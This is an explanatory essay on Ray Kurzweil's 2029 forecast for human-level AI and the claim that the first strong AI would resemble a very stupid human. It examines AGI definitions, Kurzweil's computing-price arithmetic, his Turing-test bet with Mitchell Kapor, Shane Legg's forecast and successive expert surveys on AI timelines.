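# The 2029 forecast for the first strong AI, and the claim that it would resemble a very stupid human

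## What do "strong AI" and "a very stupid human" mean?

Forecasters use "strong AI" to mean a machine with general intelligence at least equal to a person's. The best-known forecast of its arrival comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the date at 2029. People sometimes add that the first strong AI will think like a very stupid human and that cleverer machines will follow. This combined claim has no known author and is not a quotation from Kurzweil.

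Both parts of the claim depend on words that different people use very differently.

### The terms

"Strong AI" has two meanings. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used it for the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and understands things. Forecasters use it to describe what a machine can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, compared nine definitions and set Searle's aside as impractical, because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. A forecast needs an outcome that people can check, so the forecasters' meaning is the useful one here.

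Strong AI is now more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. Definitions differ on how many tasks it must do and how well. Morris and colleagues treat these as two separate scales and define levels of performance. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. Above the "Emerging" level, the comparison is only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate people. A system can be at a low level overall and still perform far above it on a few tasks.

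Other definitions are based on economics or psychology. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper tests for this using ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, including reasoning, vision, speed and storing new memories. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

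High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a much stricter term used in surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had used the same name for something easier to achieve, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. HLMI below means the strict version.

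These differences matter for forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would beat people at every task, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for the tasks and by 2116 for the occupations. An occupation seems to be a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not say for certain why they aren't.

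Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a stronger system, one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI improving AI, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner.

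Weak general AI, at the other end, is a system that can attempt the full range of human intellectual tasks but does most of them worse than an ordinary adult. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd suggests GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, as a possible example. The term "weak AI" is different and usually means narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses "AGI [weak]" for machines at the average human level, which is considerably higher than weak general AI.

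Finally, Kurzweil tied his forecast to the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine meeting their definition of HLMI would very likely pass, but passing doesn't establish that a machine meets that definition. Language models already pass some versions of the test, as Morris and colleagues point out, and in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

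### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI introduced its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026. Within days Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang, whose company had supplied the hardware, did not define AGI. OpenAI's president spoke of the start of an "AGI era". Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reported that AI researchers pushed back.

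The consultancy Forrester did have one, published a year earlier. The first of its four stages, "competent AGI", requires a system to work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, carry out linked tasks over days, notice gaps in its own knowledge and correct itself. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets this standard. Part of the evidence is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved the model's memory.

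Astra falls short of the standard of a well-educated adult. One of the ten abilities is learning new things and retaining them, and Forrester itself reports that Astra loses what it learns when the run ends. A system that scores zero on that ability cannot score above 90% overall, however good it is at the other nine. Astra falls further short of HLMI, which allows no exceptions. A human colleague can learn an employer's preferences over several months, and by Forrester's account Astra cannot.

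People can agree on every fact about Astra and still reach these opposite verdicts. But the definitions do not deserve equal weight. A system that works in one domain under close supervision is not what most people mean by "general", and Forrester sells companies advice on this subject. Older systems fail the stricter standard for a similar reason. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, notes that the well-educated-adult standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities, so a few large gaps are enough to fail.

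### Date, starting level and speed

The claim about 2029 and the stupid human combines three separate questions: when the first general AI will arrive, how capable it will be when it does, and how long it will then take to become much stronger.

Forecasters who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can disagree about how quickly things will change afterwards. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 but does not expect the "singularity", a period of runaway technological change, until 2045. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects the first AGI in 2029 or 2030, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027*, but thinks it might become superintelligent very quickly if it could rewrite its own code. Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts covered the two questions separately, so respondents could change their answer to the first by decades without changing their answers to the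 second. The median estimate was a 50% chance of their easier HLMI by 2040. Assuming HLMI existed, the median estimates for superintelligence were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

A forecast date also means little without a specified level of ability. Müller and Bostrom describe an earlier poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, which covered three levels separately. The respondents gave an even chance that a machine would pass a third-grade school exam (for nine-year-olds) by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. This is about as close as a poll comes to the claim in circulation, with something childlike around 2030 and something brilliant fifteen years later. But a machine that passes a children's exam would not necessarily be childlike at everything else.

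A machine's weak start does not determine how fast it will improve. If it begins near the bottom of the human range (the span from the weakest ordinary performer at a task to the best in the world), it might take months or decades to cross that range.

A definition of "strong AI" can settle how capable the first one will be before anyone has tested a machine. If the term means HLMI, the first one cannot be stupid, because by definition it beats human workers at every task. If it means Emerging AGI, the first one can arrive at around the level of an unskilled human, again by definition. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first one to be superhuman on many tasks from the start because current models are already superhuman in many respects. The stupid-human claim is empirical only if "first" means the first machine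 able to attempt the whole range of tasks, at whatever standard, and somebody then measures that standard. Strictly, such a machine might not count as strong AI, since it qualifies only if the "person" it has to equal can be a very stupid one.

### Three readings of "a very stupid human"

The plain reading of "a very stupid human" is **low ability across the board**. People who do badly on one mental test are likelier to do badly on others, and calling someone stupid is a crude summary of that pattern. Machines' abilities may or may not be correlated in the same way. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the work on human intelligence.

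The evidence would support this reading if the first machine that can attempt everything scored below ordinary adults on nearly every ability, by roughly similar margins. The reading would be wrong if the machine beat most adults at a good number of them. A total score cannot show which is the case. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, a total of 57%. A machine could get the same total by scoring a little under six out of ten on every ability, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new memories. The researchers therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

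A machine that reasoned as well as an ordinary adult but took a thousand hours, about six weeks, to do an hour's thinking would seem hopeless in conversation or a timed exam. If slowness were its only problem, more time or faster hardware would eliminate its mistakes. A machine that still makes mistakes with unlimited time, or makes them quickly, has some other problem.

The difference matters for what happens next, because a slow machine needs no new ideas to improve. Genewein and colleagues put the long-run growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. At that rate a thousandfold deficit would take some 17 years to close. They estimate that growth in spending and better algorithms, taken together with the hardware, multiply effective computing power by about ten a year, which would close it in three. (Both figures assume that the extra computing power can all go into speed,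 which is generous: some reasoning has to happen one step after another, and more chips do not help with that.)

**The phrase could mean a mixture of strong and weak abilities, which looks stupid in places.** This mixture is usually called "jagged". Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, reported that in March 2026 the leading models all scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where humans scored 100%. Todd, writing before Astra, describes models that know more languages than any human but are worse than almost everybody at managing a job that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

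A single system would confirm this reading if, when tested at one time, it did better than most people at some tasks and worse than nearly everyone at others. It would refute the reading if it performed at about the same level relative to people on every task, whether that level was low or high. The reading is too easy to confirm, because anyone who searches long enough will find something a machine does badly. The tasks therefore need to be fixed in advance and be ones that ordinary adults manage without trouble. ARC-AGI-3 was a fair example in March but a much weaker one after Astra's scores in September.

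It is also doubtful that "a very stupid human" describes such a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the missing memory to amnesia, and few people would call a learned person with amnesia stupid. Uneven ability also complicates the date. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AGI has no clear finish line because different capabilities will not emerge at the same time. Anyone who forecasts such a machine for 2029 therefore has to say which abilities it must have by then.

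## Where does the date 2029 come from?

Kurzweil published the date in 1999 and has kept to it since. He starts with the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, estimates how much would match a human brain, and works out when the same sum will buy that much. Then he allows some years for the software. This allowance is a judgement, but a reader can check the arithmetic before it.

### Computing power per dollar

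In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. Between 1910 and 1950 that number doubled every three years. From 1950 to 1966 it doubled every two years, and by the end of the century it was doubling every year.

Most people know the recent part of this trend as Moore's law, the observation that manufacturers fit about twice as many transistors on a chip every two years. Kurzweil thinks the trend covers earlier technologies too. Chips are the fifth on his graph, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and each replaced the one before as it neared its limits. He expected flat chips to reach their limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them.

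His explanation is that technology builds on itself. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, so each step comes sooner than the last. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the mathematics. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. That knowledge in turn grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

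V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

The solution is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the doubling time shrink, as it does on his graph.

Kurzweil chose this model to fit the data. The same appendix shows that a small change to the assumptions, such as making the growth rate of knowledge proportional to the square of existing knowledge, produces infinite knowledge on a finite date. He rejects that version because matter and energy are finite and because the historical figures match the milder curve. That is reasonable, but a model chosen this way summarises the trend and gives no separate reason to expect it to continue.

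### A brain's worth of computing

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil multiplied three rough figures. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each neuron has about 1,000 connections, and each connection does about 200 calculations a second. The product is 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second.

In 1997, $2,000 of chips specialised for neural networks (programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells) could do about 2 × 10⁹ calculations per second. The estimate for the human brain, 2 × 10¹⁶, is ten million times higher, or just over 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, the chips would reach it in 2020. An ordinary personal computer, less suited to the job, would reach it in 2025.

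Suppose the brain needs 100 times more than this. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so the date moves from 2020 to the end of 2026. If the brain needs 100 times less, the date moves back to 2013. Kurzweil uses this to argue that even large mistakes about the brain hardly matter, and he is right as long as the doublings happen every year. If they happen every two years, the same mistake moves the date by 13 years.

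*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has two estimates for the brain. A machine that reproduces what each brain region does would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and one that simulates the details of every neuron and connection would need 10¹⁹. The appendix also replaces the steady annual doubling with a formula fitted to twentieth-century data, in which S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

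S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023, so Kurzweil made that year his new date for the hardware. By the same formula, if the brain needed 10¹⁸, the hardware would not be available until late 2028, and hardware for the detailed simulation would not be available until 2031.

Prices have fallen more slowly than that. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil estimates an improvement of about 11,200-fold since the 2005 book, or a doubling roughly every sixteen months. Annual doubling over those roughly eighteen years would have given about 260,000-fold. By his own figures, computing is four or five doublings behind the pace he described in 2005, and underestimating the brain's computation a hundredfold would now mean a delay of nearly nine years. He still writes that "we have kept on schedule".

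### The years for software

A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program to think like one. Kurzweil has always accepted this, and in 2001 he called the hardware necessary but not sufficient. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he calls the software the more controversial half of the forecast.

Kurzweil's 1999 book allows about nine years for the software, from 2020 to 2029, but the formula does not produce that figure. When he moved the hardware date to 2023, he kept 2029, which cut the allowance to six years. He also expected supercomputers to match the brain by around 2010. The first strong AI would presumably run on the best machine available, whatever it cost, so on his own figures its builders would have had fast enough hardware about 19 years before they had the software. The 2029 date therefore depends much less on computer prices than the graphs suggest.

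Kurzweil's preferred way to get the software is to copy the brain. Researchers would scan frozen brains slice by slice, improve the scanners that work on living people, and eventually send robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries to record the connections from inside. But the 2029 forecast cannot depend on a complete copy. Kurzweil expected the robots to be viable by 2030, which is too late, and in the 1999 book's account of 2029, scientists have decoded fewer than half of the brain's specialised regions.

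Kurzweil also proposed training very large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand written language, and then having them read all the world's literature. He expected computers to read with understanding by the second decade of this century. This proposal has held up better than his brain-scanning route, as companies later built language models in much this way without brain scans.

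The date of 2045 for the singularity comes from a different calculation, which the research group AI Impacts reconstructed in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. He assumes that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then match the combined capacity of all human brains, and by the mid-2040s each year's output would be a billion times larger. Here Kurzweil also compares quantities of hardware and assumes that the software will be available.

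### What he predicted for 2019 and 2029

Secondary accounts of the 1999 book are unreliable. AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions, lists as failed a forecast by Kurzweil that computers would "routinely pass the Turing Test" by 2019. In the book, he makes that prediction for 2029.

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 there would be "prevalent reports" of computers passing the Turing test, but that knowledgeable observers would reject them because the judges were too unsophisticated or the interviews too short. He illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in which Molly, who has just served as a judge, says she needed about twenty minutes to spot the computer. It had talked about being angry with its daughter, and Molly, a mother herself, thought it wasn't sympathetic enough.

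The book is also inconsistent about prices. The contents page gives the price of a brain's worth of computing in 2019 as $1,000, while the chapter on that year gives it as $4,000. The chapter's figure fits the arithmetic better, because if the price is $2,000 in 2020 and halves every year, it is $4,000 a year earlier.

| Book | 2019 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $4,000 buys one brain's worth of computing. No computer has passed a valid Turing test. | $1,000 buys 1,000 brains' worth. Computers routinely pass apparently valid Turing tests, but people still argue about whether they equal humans. |
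| 2005 | By the appendix's formula, $1,000 buys about a twentieth of a brain's worth. | A computer passes the Turing test. By the formula, $1,000 buys about 120 brains' worth. |
| 2024 | Looking back, Kurzweil says AI needed a great variety of intellectual achievements by 2020 to stay on course. | A computer passes the Turing test, and is far beyond the best humans in most fields. |

Kurzweil has kept the year 2029 but changed the event he predicts for it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on his ideas, quotes his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That is far more than holding a convincing conversation, and is closer to HLMI. At the HumanX conference in April 2026, he said that AGI would come by 2029 at the latest, whereas the 1999 book had offered that year as an estimate.

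### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

One version of the forecast does have precise terms. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, $20,000 that a computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none will. The money goes to charity, either to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, or to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

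Kapor argued that people learn much of what they know from having bodies and emotions and living in the world, and that much of this is never written down. He thought a clever judge who asked the right questions would therefore detect a machine that had only read about human life. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, which rewards remembering facts, but thought it far less likely that one could match human imagination.

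Kurzweil argued from the derivation above. He also thought that written conversation is enough to test the full range of human thinking, so a text-only test is fair. He had already considered the problem of bodies in 1999, when he wrote that "a disembodied mind will quickly get depressed." He expected the machines to have physical or virtual bodies.

Kurzweil published the rules of the test as *A Wager on the Turing Test*. A committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The judges then decide whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least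 two of the foils.

Passing the test under these rules is much harder than fooling strangers in a five-minute chat. Kurzweil himself describes the rules as much more difficult than other interpretations of the Turing test. In September 2025, forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* still gave him an 85% chance of being right.

### What the machine would be like on arrival

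Kurzweil has never expected the first strong AI to be stupid. In 1999 he wrote that a computer that achieves human-level intelligence will "necessarily roar past it". Electronic circuits were already at least a million times faster than neurons, and a computer could remember billions of facts perfectly. Computers lacked only the human ability to understand language and ideas, and once they had it, they could apply it to everything anyone had ever written down.

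Computers can also copy what they learn to other computers, whereas a person who has learned French cannot copy that knowledge to a friend. Kurzweil's example is a research computer that his team spent years training to recognise speech, using thousands of hours of recordings. Anyone else's computer could then load the result in seconds.

By 2024 Kurzweil had gone further, arguing that a machine that can pass the Turing test will have to pretend to be less intelligent than it is, because a candidate that solved any maths problem instantly would obviously be a computer. This is the opposite of the claim that the first strong AI will resemble a very stupid human.

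His conclusion follows partly from what he counts as the first strong AI. A machine passes a demanding Turing test only when its weakest human skill is good enough, and by then it may have been superhuman at other things for years. Molly's computer in 2019 could hold a conversation on any subject and fool some judges, but it failed the test, so he doesn't count it. Someone looking for the first machine that can attempt the whole range of human tasks would pick an earlier and weaker one.

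The machine's speed depends on whether the hardware or the software is ready first. In the 1999 timetable the hardware is ready long before the software, so $1,000 already buys a thousand brains' worth of computing when the software arrives. Even if the brain needs 100 times more computing than Kurzweil thought, $1,000 would still buy ten brains' worth. Under the 2005 formula, however, if a machine has to simulate every neuron in detail, $1,000 in 2029 buys only about an eighth of the computing it needs, and it would think more slowly than a person unless its owner spent more.

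### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that faster hardware does not provide the knowledge needed to write the software. In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in *The Guardian* that the gulf between current computing and human-level AI was as wide as the one between current spaceflight and travel faster than light. The comparison is too harsh, since known physics rules out faster-than-light travel, while every human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible. But Winfield had a point about missing knowledge, because people can't predict a discovery by extending a smooth curve, as they can with the falling price of computing.

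Kurzweil replies that sceptics judge the future by the present rate of progress. When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed then possible. It finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. But the genome researchers knew what they had to read and roughly how much of it was left. In 1999 nobody could say what fraction of the software of intelligence already existed, so the example supports his hardware forecast better than his software forecast.

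Kurzweil has a stronger reply in his 2024 book, where he points out that neural networks let people solve problems without understanding them, because the network finds the patterns in the data itself. If that is true of intelligence in general, engineers can turn computing power into ability without a theory of how minds work, and hardware trends are some evidence about the date. But predicting the date would still require knowing how much computing power and data each ability needs, which a count of the brain's connections does not provide.

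Other critics say that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits that reach a new continent. Kurzweil agrees that every technology levels off, but argues that new ones have always taken over. He doesn't expect computing to reach its physical limits this century. The slowdown to sixteen months shows that the rate of growth can fall well before any physical limit, though it doesn't refute him.

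Another objection is that intelligence is not one quantity. Calculations per second are a rough measure of a computer's power, but a powerful computer can still lack particular abilities. Kurzweil accepts much of this. His definition of human-level intelligence includes musical talent, moving around in the physical world and responding properly to emotion, and he expects machines to overtake people at one skill after another, using chess as his model. In 1990 Garry Kasparov was confident that no computer would come close to beating him, but chess programs gained about 45 rating points a year and one beat him in 1997.

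That makes it unclear what would count as the forecast coming true, as Kurzweil seems to have recognized in 1999. In his description of 2029, machines are vastly superior to people in many ways, but people still argue about whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence "in all of its diversity".

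## What dates have AI researchers given, and how good were they?

When Kurzweil published his date in 1999, people had been forecasting human-level AI for half a century. The most famous deadline had passed in 1985.

### Forecasts by individuals

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would do well at what people now call the Turing test. By his modest standard, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questions.

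Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, was much bolder. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do", which includes plumbing and surgery as well as desk work. That same year, the statistician Irving John Good predicted that by 2000 there would be an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists both forecasts, along with a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave the year 2010. Moravec reasoned much as Kurzweil later did, by comparing the power of computers with that of the brain.

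Two other well-known forecasts were less exact. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if intelligence greater than a human's came before 2005 or after 2030.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date | What would exist |
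|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | about 2000 | A computer that an average judge often fails to spot in five minutes |
| Simon | 1965 | 1985 | Machines capable of any human work |
| Good | 1965 | 2000 | A machine far beyond every human at every intellectual activity |
| Minsky | 1967 | within a generation | A substantial solution to the problem of creating AI |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | A computer that matches a human brain |
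| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Intelligence greater than a human's |
| Legg | 2011 | 2028 | Human-level machine intelligence |

The first five dates have passed, and all five forecasts were too early, though some were further off than others. Turing was about a quarter of a century too early, since language models now pass short, lenient versions of his test. Simon's forecast has still not come true more than forty years after its deadline. Minsky's is hard to judge because he didn't say what would count as a substantial solution.

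Good and Simon wrote in the same year about very different machines. Good's was more powerful, but he predicted it would arrive only fifteen years after Simon's. Their forecasts and Kurzweil's are about different things, so the dates are not directly comparable.

Business leaders have also given dates. According to Timelines Wiki, Elon Musk said in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2029. In November 2023 he predicted that AI would surpass the smartest human within three years, a period that ended in November 2026. In 2016 Bill Gates thought human-level AI would take at least five times as long as Kurzweil said. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was then thirteen years away, so Gates's answer implies about 2081 or later.

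### Shane Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, made the forecast closest to Kurzweil's. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and he has kept to that year since.

Legg's prediction began with Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so it isn't independent support for Kurzweil's date. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had made the prediction more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer who had just read the book. He then went back to university to study AI. His long career in the field makes his refusal to change the date more interesting.

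Unlike most early forecasters, Legg gave a whole probability distribution. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as log-normal, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war happened. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The distribution of the waiting time itself is lopsided, because the machine cannot arrive before the forecast is made but could take a very long time. The mode is the most likely year, and the long tail of late dates makes the mean later.

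Those two figures are enough to recover the rest. Count T in years from 2011, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of ln T:

mode = exp(μ − σ²) = 14

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 17

Dividing the second by the first gives exp(1.5σ²) = 17/14, so σ² is about 0.13 and σ is about 0.36. The median is exp(μ) = 17 × exp(−σ²/2), which is about 15.9 years, or around 2027. Multiplying the median by exp(1.28σ) gives the 90th percentile, about 25 years, or 2036. Dividing the median by the same factor gives the 10th percentile, about 2021.

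In an interview earlier that year, Legg had given the percentiles directly.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out from his mode and mean | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |
| Given in the interview | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |

Legg's two forecasts agree almost exactly on the middle years but differ widely on the late ones. In the interview he gave a 10% chance that the machine would come after 2050, while his log-normal distribution gives less than 1%. The interview figures also fit a log-normal fairly well, but one with a mode around 2022 and a mean around 2032. He probably did not check one set of numbers against the other, and few people would. But the mismatch means that he had no settled opinion about how wrong he might be, even though he was a careful forecaster with a settled view of the date.

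On either set of figures, the chance that the machine would exist by the end of 2026 was between 40 and 50%, so if nobody accepts that it exists by then, that is only slight evidence against his forecast.

Legg also made a smaller prediction, that someone would build an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. Nobody had built quite that by the deadline at the end of 2019. The closest match readers later proposed was Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play video games, describe pictures and control a robot arm.

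In the interview, Legg called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he has kept his date but now applies it to what he calls "minimal AGI". That event is at the easy end of the scale. Kurzweil also kept his year, but he made the event harder.

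### The early surveys

People who publicly predict a date are an unrepresentative sample, because researchers who dismiss the question tend not to write books about it. Surveys are meant to avoid this bias, but the early ones reached small groups with a strong interest in the subject.

The 2009 conference poll described earlier had 21 respondents. In January 2011, participants at a conference on AGI's impacts gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. That August, 60 people answered a poll at that year's AGI conference, and nearly half expected AGI before 2030. Timelines Wiki lists both 2011 results. People who travel to a conference on building AGI are likely to think someone will build it fairly soon.

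Alexander Kruel, who ran a series of interviews for an internet forum, wrote to experts one at a time. He reached 37 of them from 2011 onwards, including Legg, and 20 gave full numerical answers. Their medians were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014). Kruel asked about AI roughly as good as humans, "or better, perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. A machine could meet that definition and still be very bad at other tasks. His is the only one of these early questions that explicitly allowed for uneven ability.

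Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and to give the years by which the survey's easier version of HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick "never". The median answers were 2023, 2048 and 2080 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2022, 2040 and 2065 among people from the AGI conferences. The enthusiasts again gave earlier dates, but only by eight years for the 50% chance.

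For all respondents together, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081. A few answers in the distant future can make the mean much later, and nobody could offset them by answering with a year before 2012. If a report gives only "the average", the date could differ by 41 years depending on which average it used.

In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that AI scientists are experts at building AI systems, not at long-range forecasting. He cited a review of more than 1,000 technology forecasts in which models and trend analyses tended to beat expert opinion. But he thought the trends that forecast well, such as the price of computing, are little help in predicting HLMI, because it also depends on breakthroughs in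 algorithms. He concluded that people should distrust confident claims that HLMI is either near or far off.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. It writes to everyone it can find who recently published at leading machine-learning venues, rather than visiting conferences on AGI. It used two venues in 2016 and 2022, and six from 2023. It has kept the wording of its questions almost unchanged, including the strict definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

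| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| late 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes. The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, more than eighteen months after the researchers answered.

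The expected date of HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved thirteen years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four venues added in the 2023 survey held much the same views as those from the original two, so the added venues do not seem to explain the change.

Most of these people would have considered Kurzweil's 2029 early but not absurd. The 2023 respondents collectively gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

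AI Impacts also asked how soon after HLMI machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 50% chance within thirty, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The 2022 and 2023 medians were 10% and 60%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 10% and 75%. The two-year figure was the same in all four surveys, although the expected date of HLMI moved fourteen years earlier between 2016 and 2023.

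These answers are slightly in tension. The median respondent also gave "about even" odds to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Someone might believe both if they think a tenfold speed-up would take a few years to start. Respondents may also have agreed with a plausible paragraph without connecting it to the number they had just written.

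These results could be skewed if the researchers who replied differ from those who didn't. About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that respondents were paid, partly to attract people without strong feelings about the subject. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied at 84% of the usual rate. They tend to expect HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, Portfolio notes, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. Including more of them would probably also make the date earlier, if they share their employers' opinions.

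The same document accepts that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

### Surveys from 2026

Two more recent surveys give answers about twenty years apart.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry about a demanding form of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a system on sale must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

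The 2050 date is conditional, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" would misreport it. Multiplying by the probability of the condition gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts an even chance around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. The panel was also forecasting when people would agree that AGI had arrived. Judging by the reactions to GPT-6 Astra, people may still be arguing about that years after the machine goes on sale.

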